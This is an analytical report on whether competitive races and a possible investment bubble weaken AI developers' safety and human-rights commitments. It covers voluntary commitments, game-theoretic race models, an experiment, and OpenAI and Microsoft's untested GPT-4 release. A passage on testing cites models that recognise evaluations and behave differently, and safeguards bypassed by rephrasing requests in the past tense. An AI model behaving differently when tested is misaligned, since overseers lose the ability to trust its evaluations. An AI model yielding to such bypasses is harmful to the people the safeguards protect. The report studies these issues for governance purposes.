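# Whether Competition and a Possible AI Bubble Weaken Developers' Ethical and Human-Rights Commitments

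## What developers promised, what presses on them, and what would show a link

Do companies that build generative AI keep their promises on safety and human rights less well when a rival is about to launch a competing product, or when investors expect fast growth? Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. OpenAI made them a mass product when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Character.AI also offer chatbots. All six companies have publicly said they take care to prevent harm. Some have since shortened their tests, rewritten their policies, or released products they soon had to restrict or withdraw. People who agree on these facts disagree about the cause.

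AI companies took the content of their human-rights promises from a United Nations standard that covers every industry. They developed their safety promises themselves and through agreements they made with governments in 2023 and 2024.

### Promises about human rights

The standard is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Its central idea for business is that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm to those rights that they have a part in. This responsibility applies to companies of every size and sector, even where the local government neglects human rights. States have legal duties under human-rights treaties, but the Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, so companies acquire no legal duties from them. A company that ignores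 the Principles may lose customers or reputation, but no court will enforce them as such.

To meet the responsibility, a company needs a public policy approved by its most senior leaders, a process of human rights due diligence, and a way to remedy the harm it does. Due diligence in a takeover looks for risks to the buyer, but human rights due diligence looks for risks to other people. The company assesses the harm that its activities cause or might cause, and gives somebody the authority and budget to act on the findings. It tracks whether the measures work, partly by asking the people affected, and reports what it has done in enough detail for outsiders to judge. It repeats this process for as long as the activity lasts. For product releases, the timing of the assessment matters most. A company should assess harm before any major decision, and the official commentary gives a product launch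 as an example.

A human rights impact assessment is a study of how one product or activity could harm people's rights. Companies seldom publish one in full, but BSR, a consultancy and business network whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, published *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* in 2025. The assessors start with all internationally recognised rights and work out which ones a product could harm, and for whom. They consult the people at risk, or their advocates where direct contact is impossible. Then they rank the harms by severity, which combines how many people are affected, how grave the harm is to each, and how far a remedy could restore victims to their earlier position. They pay particular attention to groups with less power to defend themselves.

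An image generator that can undress a person in a photograph could harm almost anyone with a picture online. The humiliation is grave, and copies keep circulating after the original is removed. Under this method, the harm therefore ranks near the top, and the company should address it before milder ones. Although the user makes the picture, a company can contribute to the harm by enabling it, and a company that does so should stop and help with the remedy. BSR also states explicitly that a product's benefits do not cancel its harms, so a company cannot justify harm to some people by pointing to its satisfied users.

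Remedy can mean an apology, compensation, or a change that stops the harm from recurring. The United Nations standard recommends that companies run their own complaint channels, open to anyone affected, with a known procedure and an estimated time for each stage. For a chatbot, those affected would include people who never used it, such as the woman in the photograph.

Generative AI affects many rights. A model can compromise privacy by repeating personal details from its training data, and equality by stereotyping some groups or serving them worse. It can limit free expression and access to information by refusing to discuss a subject or giving slanted answers about it. Children have their own rights under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and BSR lists women and children among the most likely victims of nonconsensual sexual images made with AI.

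### Promises about safety

Many of the companies' own principles are lists of values such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Companies interpret these words differently, and such lists give outsiders little to check. Some developers have also published specific commitments, such as never to build a certain kind of product or to stop work on a model under stated conditions. These are far easier to compare with later conduct.

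Governments then collected promises from groups of companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to have both staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. They also agreed to share information about dangers, guard the numerical weights that make up unreleased models, reward outsiders who report faults, and help users recognise AI-made sound and images. They promised to study societal risks, including bias and risks to privacy and children, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. For every significant new model, they would publish a report of its abilities, its limits and the safety tests they had run. Developers now do this mainly in documents called system cards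 or model cards.

The White House commitments have serious defects as a standard for judging companies. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any on the market at the time. Those provisions therefore exclude a companion chatbot built on a modest model, and may exclude a routine update to a famous one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, that the wording is often too vague to decide whether a company has complied. For example, one commitment obliges companies "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what would breach it. Wang and colleagues had to break the text into thirty yes-or-no questions to score the companies. Nobody set up a way to monitor the signatories, which numbered sixteen after Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments did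 outlast the Biden administration, and the paper notes that the end of President Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them.

The agreement at the AI summit in Seoul is stricter. In May 2024 the UK government announced, with South Korea, that sixteen companies had signed, this time including xAI and firms from China and the Middle East. According to AGORA's archive copy of the agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. A safety framework sets out which model abilities would require which safeguards, and when the developer would stop. The companies were to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax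 and 01.ai signed later, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others it trusts. It may also change its approach over time if it publishes the change and its reasons. A developer that loosens its framework and explains why therefore still complies with the wording of the commitments, even if the explanation is unconvincing.

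### Where the two kinds of promise meet and part

Safety work and human-rights work overlap. Red-teaming for bias protects equality, and both kinds of work include protecting children. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) turns the United Nations' human-rights due diligence into a procedure for testing models. The procedure is to identify the tasks in which a model could plausibly harm someone's rights, design measures of the risk, and compare the results across settings. BSR also treats safety work and human-rights work as complements.

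They differ in what they cover and whom they consult. The Seoul text concerns severe risks from the most capable models, and the tests it prompts check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House text uses the term "human rights" or offers a remedy to people harmed by a product. A developer could pass every test in its safety framework and still release an image tool that seriously harms people.

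Ordinary safety and fairness tests may miss violations of rights. *UDHRBench* (2026) introduces a set of tests built on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its results do not track those of the usual tests. The paper attributes the most common failure to training chatbots with human feedback, which rewards answers that weigh one interest against another. International law allows no such weighing for slavery or torture, but an answer that does it politely will pass a filter for offensive language. Although the paper tested what models write and not how companies behave, its results mean that good safety scores are weak evidence that a company has kept a human-rights promise.

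The two can also conflict. *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2024) reports a study that compared the usage rules of six chatbots with international standards on free expression. It found the rules on hate speech and misinformation too broad and vague. Google's, for example, barred any content that "promotes or encourages hatred", and the chatbot Pi barred whatever might spread misinformation, much of which those standards protect. Calvet-Bademunt's organisation campaigns for free speech, and he grants that companies have legal and commercial reasons for caution. Still, the finding affects how to read the cases, because a company that loosens a filter may be giving in to commercial pressure or correcting a rule that was too strict, and the looser filter looks the same either way.

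### Competition and investors' expectations

A developer that spends two more months on testing gives rivals two more months to win customers, some of whom will not come back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced "The race starts today" when the company launched a search engine with a built-in chatbot in February 2023. BSR, which recalls the remark, thinks such haste can leave developers unable to assess risks thoroughly before a launch. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that a firm that delays a model for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious one. It adds that much of the harm falls on third parties, such as the victims of fake sexual images, so the developer does not bear all the harm its haste causes. Economists call this a market failure. A race dynamic arises when each developer takes more risk than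 it would like because it expects rivals to gain if it holds back.

BSR gets its income from large companies, including several AI developers, so it had little reason to exaggerate a point that embarrasses them. Even so, both publications describe an incentive, and neither shows that a particular company cut a particular test because of it. It is also not clear that less competition would be better for human rights. Calvet-Bademunt fears a market in which a few companies decide what millions of people may write and read.

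The other pressure comes from investors. Those who pay far more for a developer's shares than its present earnings justify are betting that it will gain users, that each user will use its products more, and that it will have new products to sell. Managers who delay a launch put that growth in doubt and could lower the price at which the company next raises money. Employees who hold shares also benefit when that price is high.

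A financial bubble is a rise in an asset's price far beyond what its future earnings can justify, which lasts as long as buyers expect to resell at a higher price. Several features of the AI boom have made economists and investors suspect one. Companies are spending on data centres far ahead of the revenue those centres bring in, increasingly with borrowed money. Chip makers invest in AI companies that then buy their chips, so the chip makers are funding some of their own sales. A handful of firms makes up a large part of the stock market's value. Several big banks disagree and attribute the prices to real growth in earnings. Nobody can settle the question yet, because the answer depends on earnings that are years away.

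Whether AI is in a bubble matters less to the keeping of promises than one might think, because managers who must justify a high valuation feel the pressure whether or not it later proves sound. A suspected bubble adds a deadline. If executives fear that the money will run out, they have a reason to launch products, raise funds or list their shares while they still can. The effects of competition and investors' expectations also differ somewhat. Google and Meta had large advertising profits before the boom, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI have depended on outside money. If investors' expectations weaken promises directly, and not only by increasing competition, promises should have weakened more at the companies that needed to raise funds.

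### The case for early and gradual release

Developers respond that they learn more about harm by releasing products early and in steps than by keeping them in the laboratory, because real users do things that testers don't think of. OpenAI, which calls this approach iterative deployment, has made the argument most prominently. Developers also argue that early mistakes are smaller because the models are weaker, and that gradual release gives the public and lawmakers time to adjust. On this view, a short test followed by a monitored release may protect people better than a long test followed by a sudden release.

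Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. In another, a model with strong test scores gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers in some of more than 300,000 real conversations. People have also got past safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and more weeks of the same testing would not fix that.

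But the argument for gradual release does not justify skipping the tests that do work. A company can learn from harm only after someone has suffered it, and an improved version does nothing for the family of someone who has died. The United Nations standard tells companies to prevent first the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. The argument also fails when the release is not gradual, as when a company gives a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in one day. A company that lets the public download a model's weights cannot take them back. Hurried and careful companies can both use the argument, but a careful one starts with a small group, decides beforehand what would make it stop, looks for harm after the launch, and acts on what it finds. Such a release fits human rights due diligence well, since due diligence should continue for the whole life of a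 product.

### What would show a link

A developer's commitment can weaken only if the developer made one. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the sixteen companies that made commitments to the White House. Character.AI was on neither list as of February 2025, when the Seoul list was last extended. If its safeguards for children were poor, it may have broken the law or its own published rules, and it may have fallen short of a United Nations standard that applies to every company, but it did not break a Seoul commitment. Whether a developer broke a promise also depends on the promise's exact wording, scope and date.

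Where a promise did weaken, the evidence that competition or investors' money was the cause comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timing alone: the change came close to a rival's launch or a round of fund-raising | These events are so frequent that almost any change falls near one |
| 2 | Accounts by former staff or plaintiffs | They may have a grievance, want damages, or have seen only part of the decision |
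| 3 | Internal documents or sworn testimony | Opponents often choose which documents the public sees, and one manager's message may not be the company's reason |
| 4 | The company's own statement that competition was the reason | It can shift blame to rivals, or serve as an argument for regulating everyone |

The company's own statement is the strongest evidence because a company usually has good reason to deny that it put its market position before its promises. But the stated reason may not be the real one, and no one can observe what the company would have done without rivals. Even the best evidence is therefore open to other explanations, four of which recur.

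Governments that had spoken of danger in 2023 spoke mostly of investment by the Paris summit of February 2025. *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, warned of a "race to the bottom". It mainly criticised governments, so it is better evidence for a political explanation than for commercial pressure on any one developer. If politics weakened developers' commitments, the weakening should follow the shift in government and also appear at companies under little threat from rivals. Political and commercial causes cannot be fully separated, however, because governments have also come to treat AI as a contest, and Bengio and colleagues note that countries face the same trade-off between speed and safety as firms do.

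Software can now run many checks that experts once made by hand, so a few days of testing may cover what used to take months. The length of a test period therefore proves little about how thorough the testing was. Judging that requires knowing which risks the developer tested for, whether third-party evaluators (outside bodies that test a model for dangerous abilities) had enough time with the model, and whether they examined the version released to the public.

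Or the company may have changed its mind about the risk. Developers wrote their early rules for models that did not yet exist, and some fears will have proved exaggerated. Sincere revisions should come with new evidence, published no later than the new rules, and should sometimes make the rules stricter. This explanation is much less convincing if a company relaxes a rule just as the rule is about to delay a product and cites no evidence it lacked a year earlier.

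Finally, people make mistakes, such as misreading a result or making a harmless-looking change that has an effect nobody foresaw. The useful evidence is whether anyone gave a warning, whether the usual checks took place, and how fast the company fixed the problem once it knew. Competitive pressure can still contribute to a mistake, because people in a hurry make more of them. To rule out competition as a cause, a company would have to show that its staff would have missed the fault even with more time.

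## Models of an AI race and experiments that test them

The claim that competition makes developers less careful leaves open which developers would cut corners, by how much, and what would stop them. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with game theory, which works out what each player would do when its rivals also act in their own interest. The models are deliberately simple. They cannot show that any company broke a promise because of a rival, but they do show what pattern to expect if competition is the cause.

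### A race that a careless team can win

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 technical report; 2016 journal article). In that model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 causes a disaster six times in ten, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

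Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e measures how much the team dislikes losing. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by D = 0.2, and both have e = 0.5. If the leader keeps a safety level of 0.4, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2. Its AI would then work only about one time in five, so winning is worth about 0.2 to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability 0.4, and the follower values that success at 0.5. Staying behind is therefore also worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

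If the leader chose a higher safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower and staying behind 0.3, so it would overtake. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being overtaken. In general, the follower compares s − D, its payoff from overtaking, with s(1 − e), its payoff from letting the leader win. The two are equal when s = D/e, which is the rule that Armstrong and colleagues give for the leader's safety, with a maximum of 1.

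The leader in this example would like to be safer, but the follower is too close. If the lead shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety falls to zero. If the teams care less about losing (e = 0.2), the original small lead is enough for complete safety. For companies, e could stand for how much business they would lose if a rival won the race.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for different numbers of teams and amounts of information. Here capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the widest possible gap between two teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

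| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the gap between the best team and the next best tends to be smaller. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

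Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how information affects safety in their model. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose the highest safety level. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Knowing every team's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, although it can be safer when capability matters little and the teams do not much mind losing.

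Two assumptions limit how far this model applies to chatbots. The first is that the race ends when one team wins, whereas Google, Anthropic and others stayed in business after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second is that a disaster is equally bad for every team, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), an extension of the model, states explicitly. In the model, only the fear of this shared disaster keeps the teams careful. But when an image generator undresses a woman in a photograph, most of the harm falls on her, and the developer's rivals lose nothing. A model of that case would need another reason for a developer to be careful.

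### When customers, courts and regulators reward care

Companies in most industries compete without selling ever more dangerous products. In a talk that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced as *Having our cake and eating it too*, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked why competition does not lead these companies to skimp on safety more often. She answered that customers avoid products known to be dangerous, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators forbid the worst harms. Where these incentives are strong, a careless company does not gain by being first, so its victory in the model above would be worth less than 1.

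Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that a race can occur, but only under certain conditions. They argue that existing incentives to develop AI responsibly may be weaker than is ideal, and that competition may then make matters worse. The result is a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them take care, but none wants to be the only one that does. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI added that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing. Cooperation requires them to take proper precautions, which they are more likely to do if they are confident that their competitors will.

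The strength of these incentives for generative AI depends partly on what customers can see. Chatbot users cannot see how long the company tested the product or what the testers found, so they cannot punish it for poor testing. Victims who never used the product are not customers. A business that buys access to a model for its staff is better placed because it can ask for test results before signing a contract.

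Liability works better for some harms than for others. An article on the legal website Lawfare points out that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to take care once the possible damages exceed that amount, and victims bear the rest of the loss. The article calls this AI's judgment-proof problem and argues that the race between developers makes it worse. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any developer could pay if its system helped someone spread a worse virus. The argument is much weaker for most of the harms in this report's cases. Google and Meta can afford damages for a death or a fake sexual image, so a lawsuit could change what they do, provided that the victim can prove who was responsible. Another Lawfare article favours a role for the courts but still treats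 lawsuits as secondary to regulation.

The conditional view makes a race harder to prove. Competition is a plausible cause of weak testing if a company that tests poorly gains users while careful rivals lose them, and no court or regulator steps in. But the market may be pushing companies towards safety if careless ones lose business customers or pay large settlements.

### When firms would slow down without being told to

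In the Armstrong model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to its rivals' choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

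Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 if its technology advances at full speed while its rival's stands still, and shrinks at a rate of 1 in the reverse case. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both keep pace with safety. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to growth, so both firms are better off keeping pace with safety if racing causes disasters at a rate above 0.5.

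If its rival will keep racing regardless, a firm that slows to the pace of safety loses half of its growth rate of 2, which is 1. It will therefore slow down alone only if the rate of disaster is above 1. When that rate is between 0.5 and 1, it is stable for both firms to race or for both to hold back, because each does what it expects the other to do. Both firms would prefer that they both hold back, but neither can bring this about alone.

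When the risk rate is below 0.5, the two firms never settle into permanently keeping pace with safety, because either would gain by breaking away. Above 1, it no longer makes sense for both to always race. These two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety, α the growth from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. The paper also covers risks that rise as technology moves further ahead of safety, replacing the fixed rate with an average of the risk along the race.

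In the outcome where firms hold back, the one that is behind still races until it catches up. The leader may stop and wait, but only if technology is not too far ahead of safety. Otherwise, waiting costs the leader too much profit and still leaves it exposed to the danger, so it keeps going. In one example, the risk lies between the two limits and the rival will race regardless. For each unit of its initial profit, the leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make it race.

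Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop technology in secret and reveal it only when they release it. The longer a rival takes to notice, the bigger the lead a firm can build and the more tempting it is to break away. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten this delay and help both firms hold back. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten a team into cutting safety. When firms keep responding to each other, the same information also lets a firm punish its rival for racing, and the expectation of punishment can deter the rival. This setting looks closer to the real one, since developers watch each other's releases for years.

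The model predicts that firms will race when the risks are product harms like those in the coming cases. In the model, firms hold back because a disaster would end their own profits, and they race when that risk is low. A chatbot that harms a few children does not normally end its developer's profits, and is even less likely to end its rivals'. Courts and regulators could change this by making the harm costly to the firm that caused it.

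### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect with a model of three developers, each deciding what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster brings a developer's profits forward and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. Each developer keeps the whole gain from being early but counts only a third of the extra risk it creates, because it ignores the other two developers' losses.

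With these assumptions, the three companies put half their computing power into capability research and get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. On Gan's measure, a racing company would accept another month of delay only if the delay cut the accumulated risk by at least 8.3 percentage points, while under the common rule a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

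Gan then asks how much of the gap comes from the prize and how much from the companies' neglect of each other's losses. The answer depends on which he removes first. If he removes the prize first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, so the prize accounts for 91% of the gap. If he first makes companies count all the risk their own research creates, the prize accounts for only 39%. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

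In this model, one company slowing down alone does little to reduce the risk. If one of the three slows to the level of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. The race also speeds up with more competitors. Each company uses 11% of its computing power for research when there are two companies, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four.

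Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but not to any limit on speed. In the model, the accord can make development safer without making it slower. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, each would use part of the gain to race harder, and the risk would fall to about 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to about 4%.

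These figures are illustrations, as Gan says. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the prize to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be for companies to race at that speed, given the other assumptions, but it cannot test whether the prize drives them to do so. In the model, no prize could produce that speed if the chance of catastrophe were below 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10%, but argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a very fast takeoff. The direction of the results is more believable than their size. One company's restraint helps less than a rule for everybody, and safety work can allow companies to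 go faster.

### People playing the race

Experiments can check whether people behave as these models assume. In one family of models, which includes *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams develop AI over a series of rounds and follow or ignore safety precautions. The more often the winner has ignored them, the more likely a disaster is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned this into a game for real players. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment.

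Each player played a technology company competing with one rival. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

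Only the winner risked a "setback", which wiped out everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The prize was so much larger than the other payments that choosing Unsafe occasionally raised a player's average earnings even at the highest ceiling. In a nine-round game at that ceiling, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for a player who always chose Safe.

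Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often with a 90% ceiling than with a 60% ceiling. They also predicted that players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe in about 56% of rounds at both ceilings. A group added later with a 10% ceiling chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of rounds. But 69% of the players in that group were from South Africa, against 23% of those with the 60% ceiling, so the groups differed in more than the risk. The difference was no longer statistically clear when the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics and left out the first round.

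The main finding came from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. Players were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with more than double the odds in one version of the analysis. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, and those ahead took fewer. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often afterward.

The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of being ahead only narrowly reached statistical significance, and only in an analysis that included each player's first choice. That effect applied to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the relation was slightly reversed. Even the effect of the rival's last move was smaller, and narrowly missed significance, in the preplanned analysis, which allowed some pairs to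 be riskier than others from the start. The apparent copying may partly reflect chance pairings of players who were both inclined to take risks.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. The players risked only their own money, with no harm to anyone else, and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A company has lawyers, regulators, a reputation and a board, and its decisions pass through many people, so a laboratory game does not show what companies do. At most, this one makes it plausible that people respond to a rival's carelessness with their own, a pattern one can look for in companies' decisions.

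### What experts think of the danger

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 people who study AI risks to rate the severity of 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics" received an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%. If governments and companies took practical and cost-effective measures, they thought the chance would fall to about 7%, one of the larger reductions in the study.

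The ranking is weak evidence that competition reduces safety. The description the experts received already said that a race increases the risk of unsafe releases, so they judged how bad that would be, not whether it happens. Experts also rated only the risks they knew well. When all of them chose their three greatest worries from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Several people who have written about AI races, including Han, are co-authors of the study. Many of the co-authors also served on the panel, so its judgement is informed but not independent of the theory.

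### What to look for in the cases

If these models are roughly right, we should expect the company that is behind to cut corners first. In the worked example, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.4, and the follower can catch up only by going below 0.2. We should also expect Google to have loosened its precautions after ChatGPT appeared, and a late entrant such as xAI to have taken few from the start. Leaders should remain careful while their lead is comfortable and hurry when it shrinks. Anthropic has made a similar point in its policy by making a pause conditional on having a lead.

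Under these models, we would also expect a company to shorten its tests or loosen its rules when a close rival is about to launch a similar product or has just lowered its own standard. We would expect it to return to stricter rules if its rivals do, which would be harder to explain by a change of mind about the risk. If a company loosens a rule when no rival is close, the models do little to explain the change, and another explanation, such as politics or new evidence, becomes more likely.

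Fear of a shared disaster should restrain companies, but only if each expects the others to hold back too. When the harm falls on users and bystanders, restraint has to come from customers who can check the product, courts that make the developer pay damages, or rules that also apply to its rivals. Restraint should therefore be among the weakest for companion chatbots aimed at teenagers, at least until lawsuits begin, because teenagers cannot inspect the company's tests.

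None of these models includes investors or a bubble. Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest. In it, firms that care less about distant profits are more likely to race. A company that must raise money within months has to give less weight to distant profits, whatever its managers would prefer. This is one reason to expect more haste at companies that depend on outside money.

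## Shorter safety tests and late safety reports at OpenAI and Google

If competition makes developers less careful, testing time should be one of the first things to shrink, because tests can delay a launch. Former staff and reporters have given figures for several OpenAI models, and these fall from about six months in 2023 to a few days in 2025. The dispute over OpenAI's reviews goes back to a model that reached users in 2022 before its review.

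### The version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tried out in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main corporate partner and a major investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the two companies agreed that models reaching certain levels of ability would be reviewed before their first release. It adds that they did this well before any regulator or outside agreement required it, and that they reviewed GPT-4 under this process.

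In 2022, however, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Users did not know which model they were using, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 publicly until March 2023.

The test became public years later, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described it to The New York Times in 2024, in an article the NZ Herald also carried. He had heard that Microsoft never got the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a review. The denial was somewhat plausible, because Microsoft had already told Semafor, for its article *Early testers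 reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 on "earlier models".

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), it found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Microsoft has now confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Kokotajlo was right about the central fact, although he knew it only secondhand, and the company's flat denial was wrong. That is a reason not to dismiss other former employees' claims merely because a company contradicts them.

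On this account, Microsoft is mainly to blame for the release, and OpenAI is to blame for what it did afterwards. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

### What witnesses said under oath

The test came up again in May 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it through xAI, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for turning a charity into a business. His lawyers used the skipped review as evidence that OpenAI had come to put products ahead of safety.

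Rosie Campbell worked on the team that prepared OpenAI for more powerful AI, and left in 2024 after the company dissolved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she testified that the model in India did not itself present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." A company that skips reviews when the danger is small may also skip them when it is large. She also testified that OpenAI became more product-focused while she was there. Under cross-examination, she accepted that the company probably needed a great deal of money to reach its goal, and that its approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than xAI's.

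Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board until November 2023, said the board could not oversee the business on behalf of a charity, as it was supposed to, because it did not trust the information it received. TechCrunch lists the India test among the reasons the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. According to Madhyamam's summary, McCauley heard of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, but the board member Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

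The board also got no notice of ChatGPT's launch. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, another former member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness. Before the trial, Altman said in an interview quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* that OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that it had discussed a release plan with the board, and that the underlying model had been available for about eight months.

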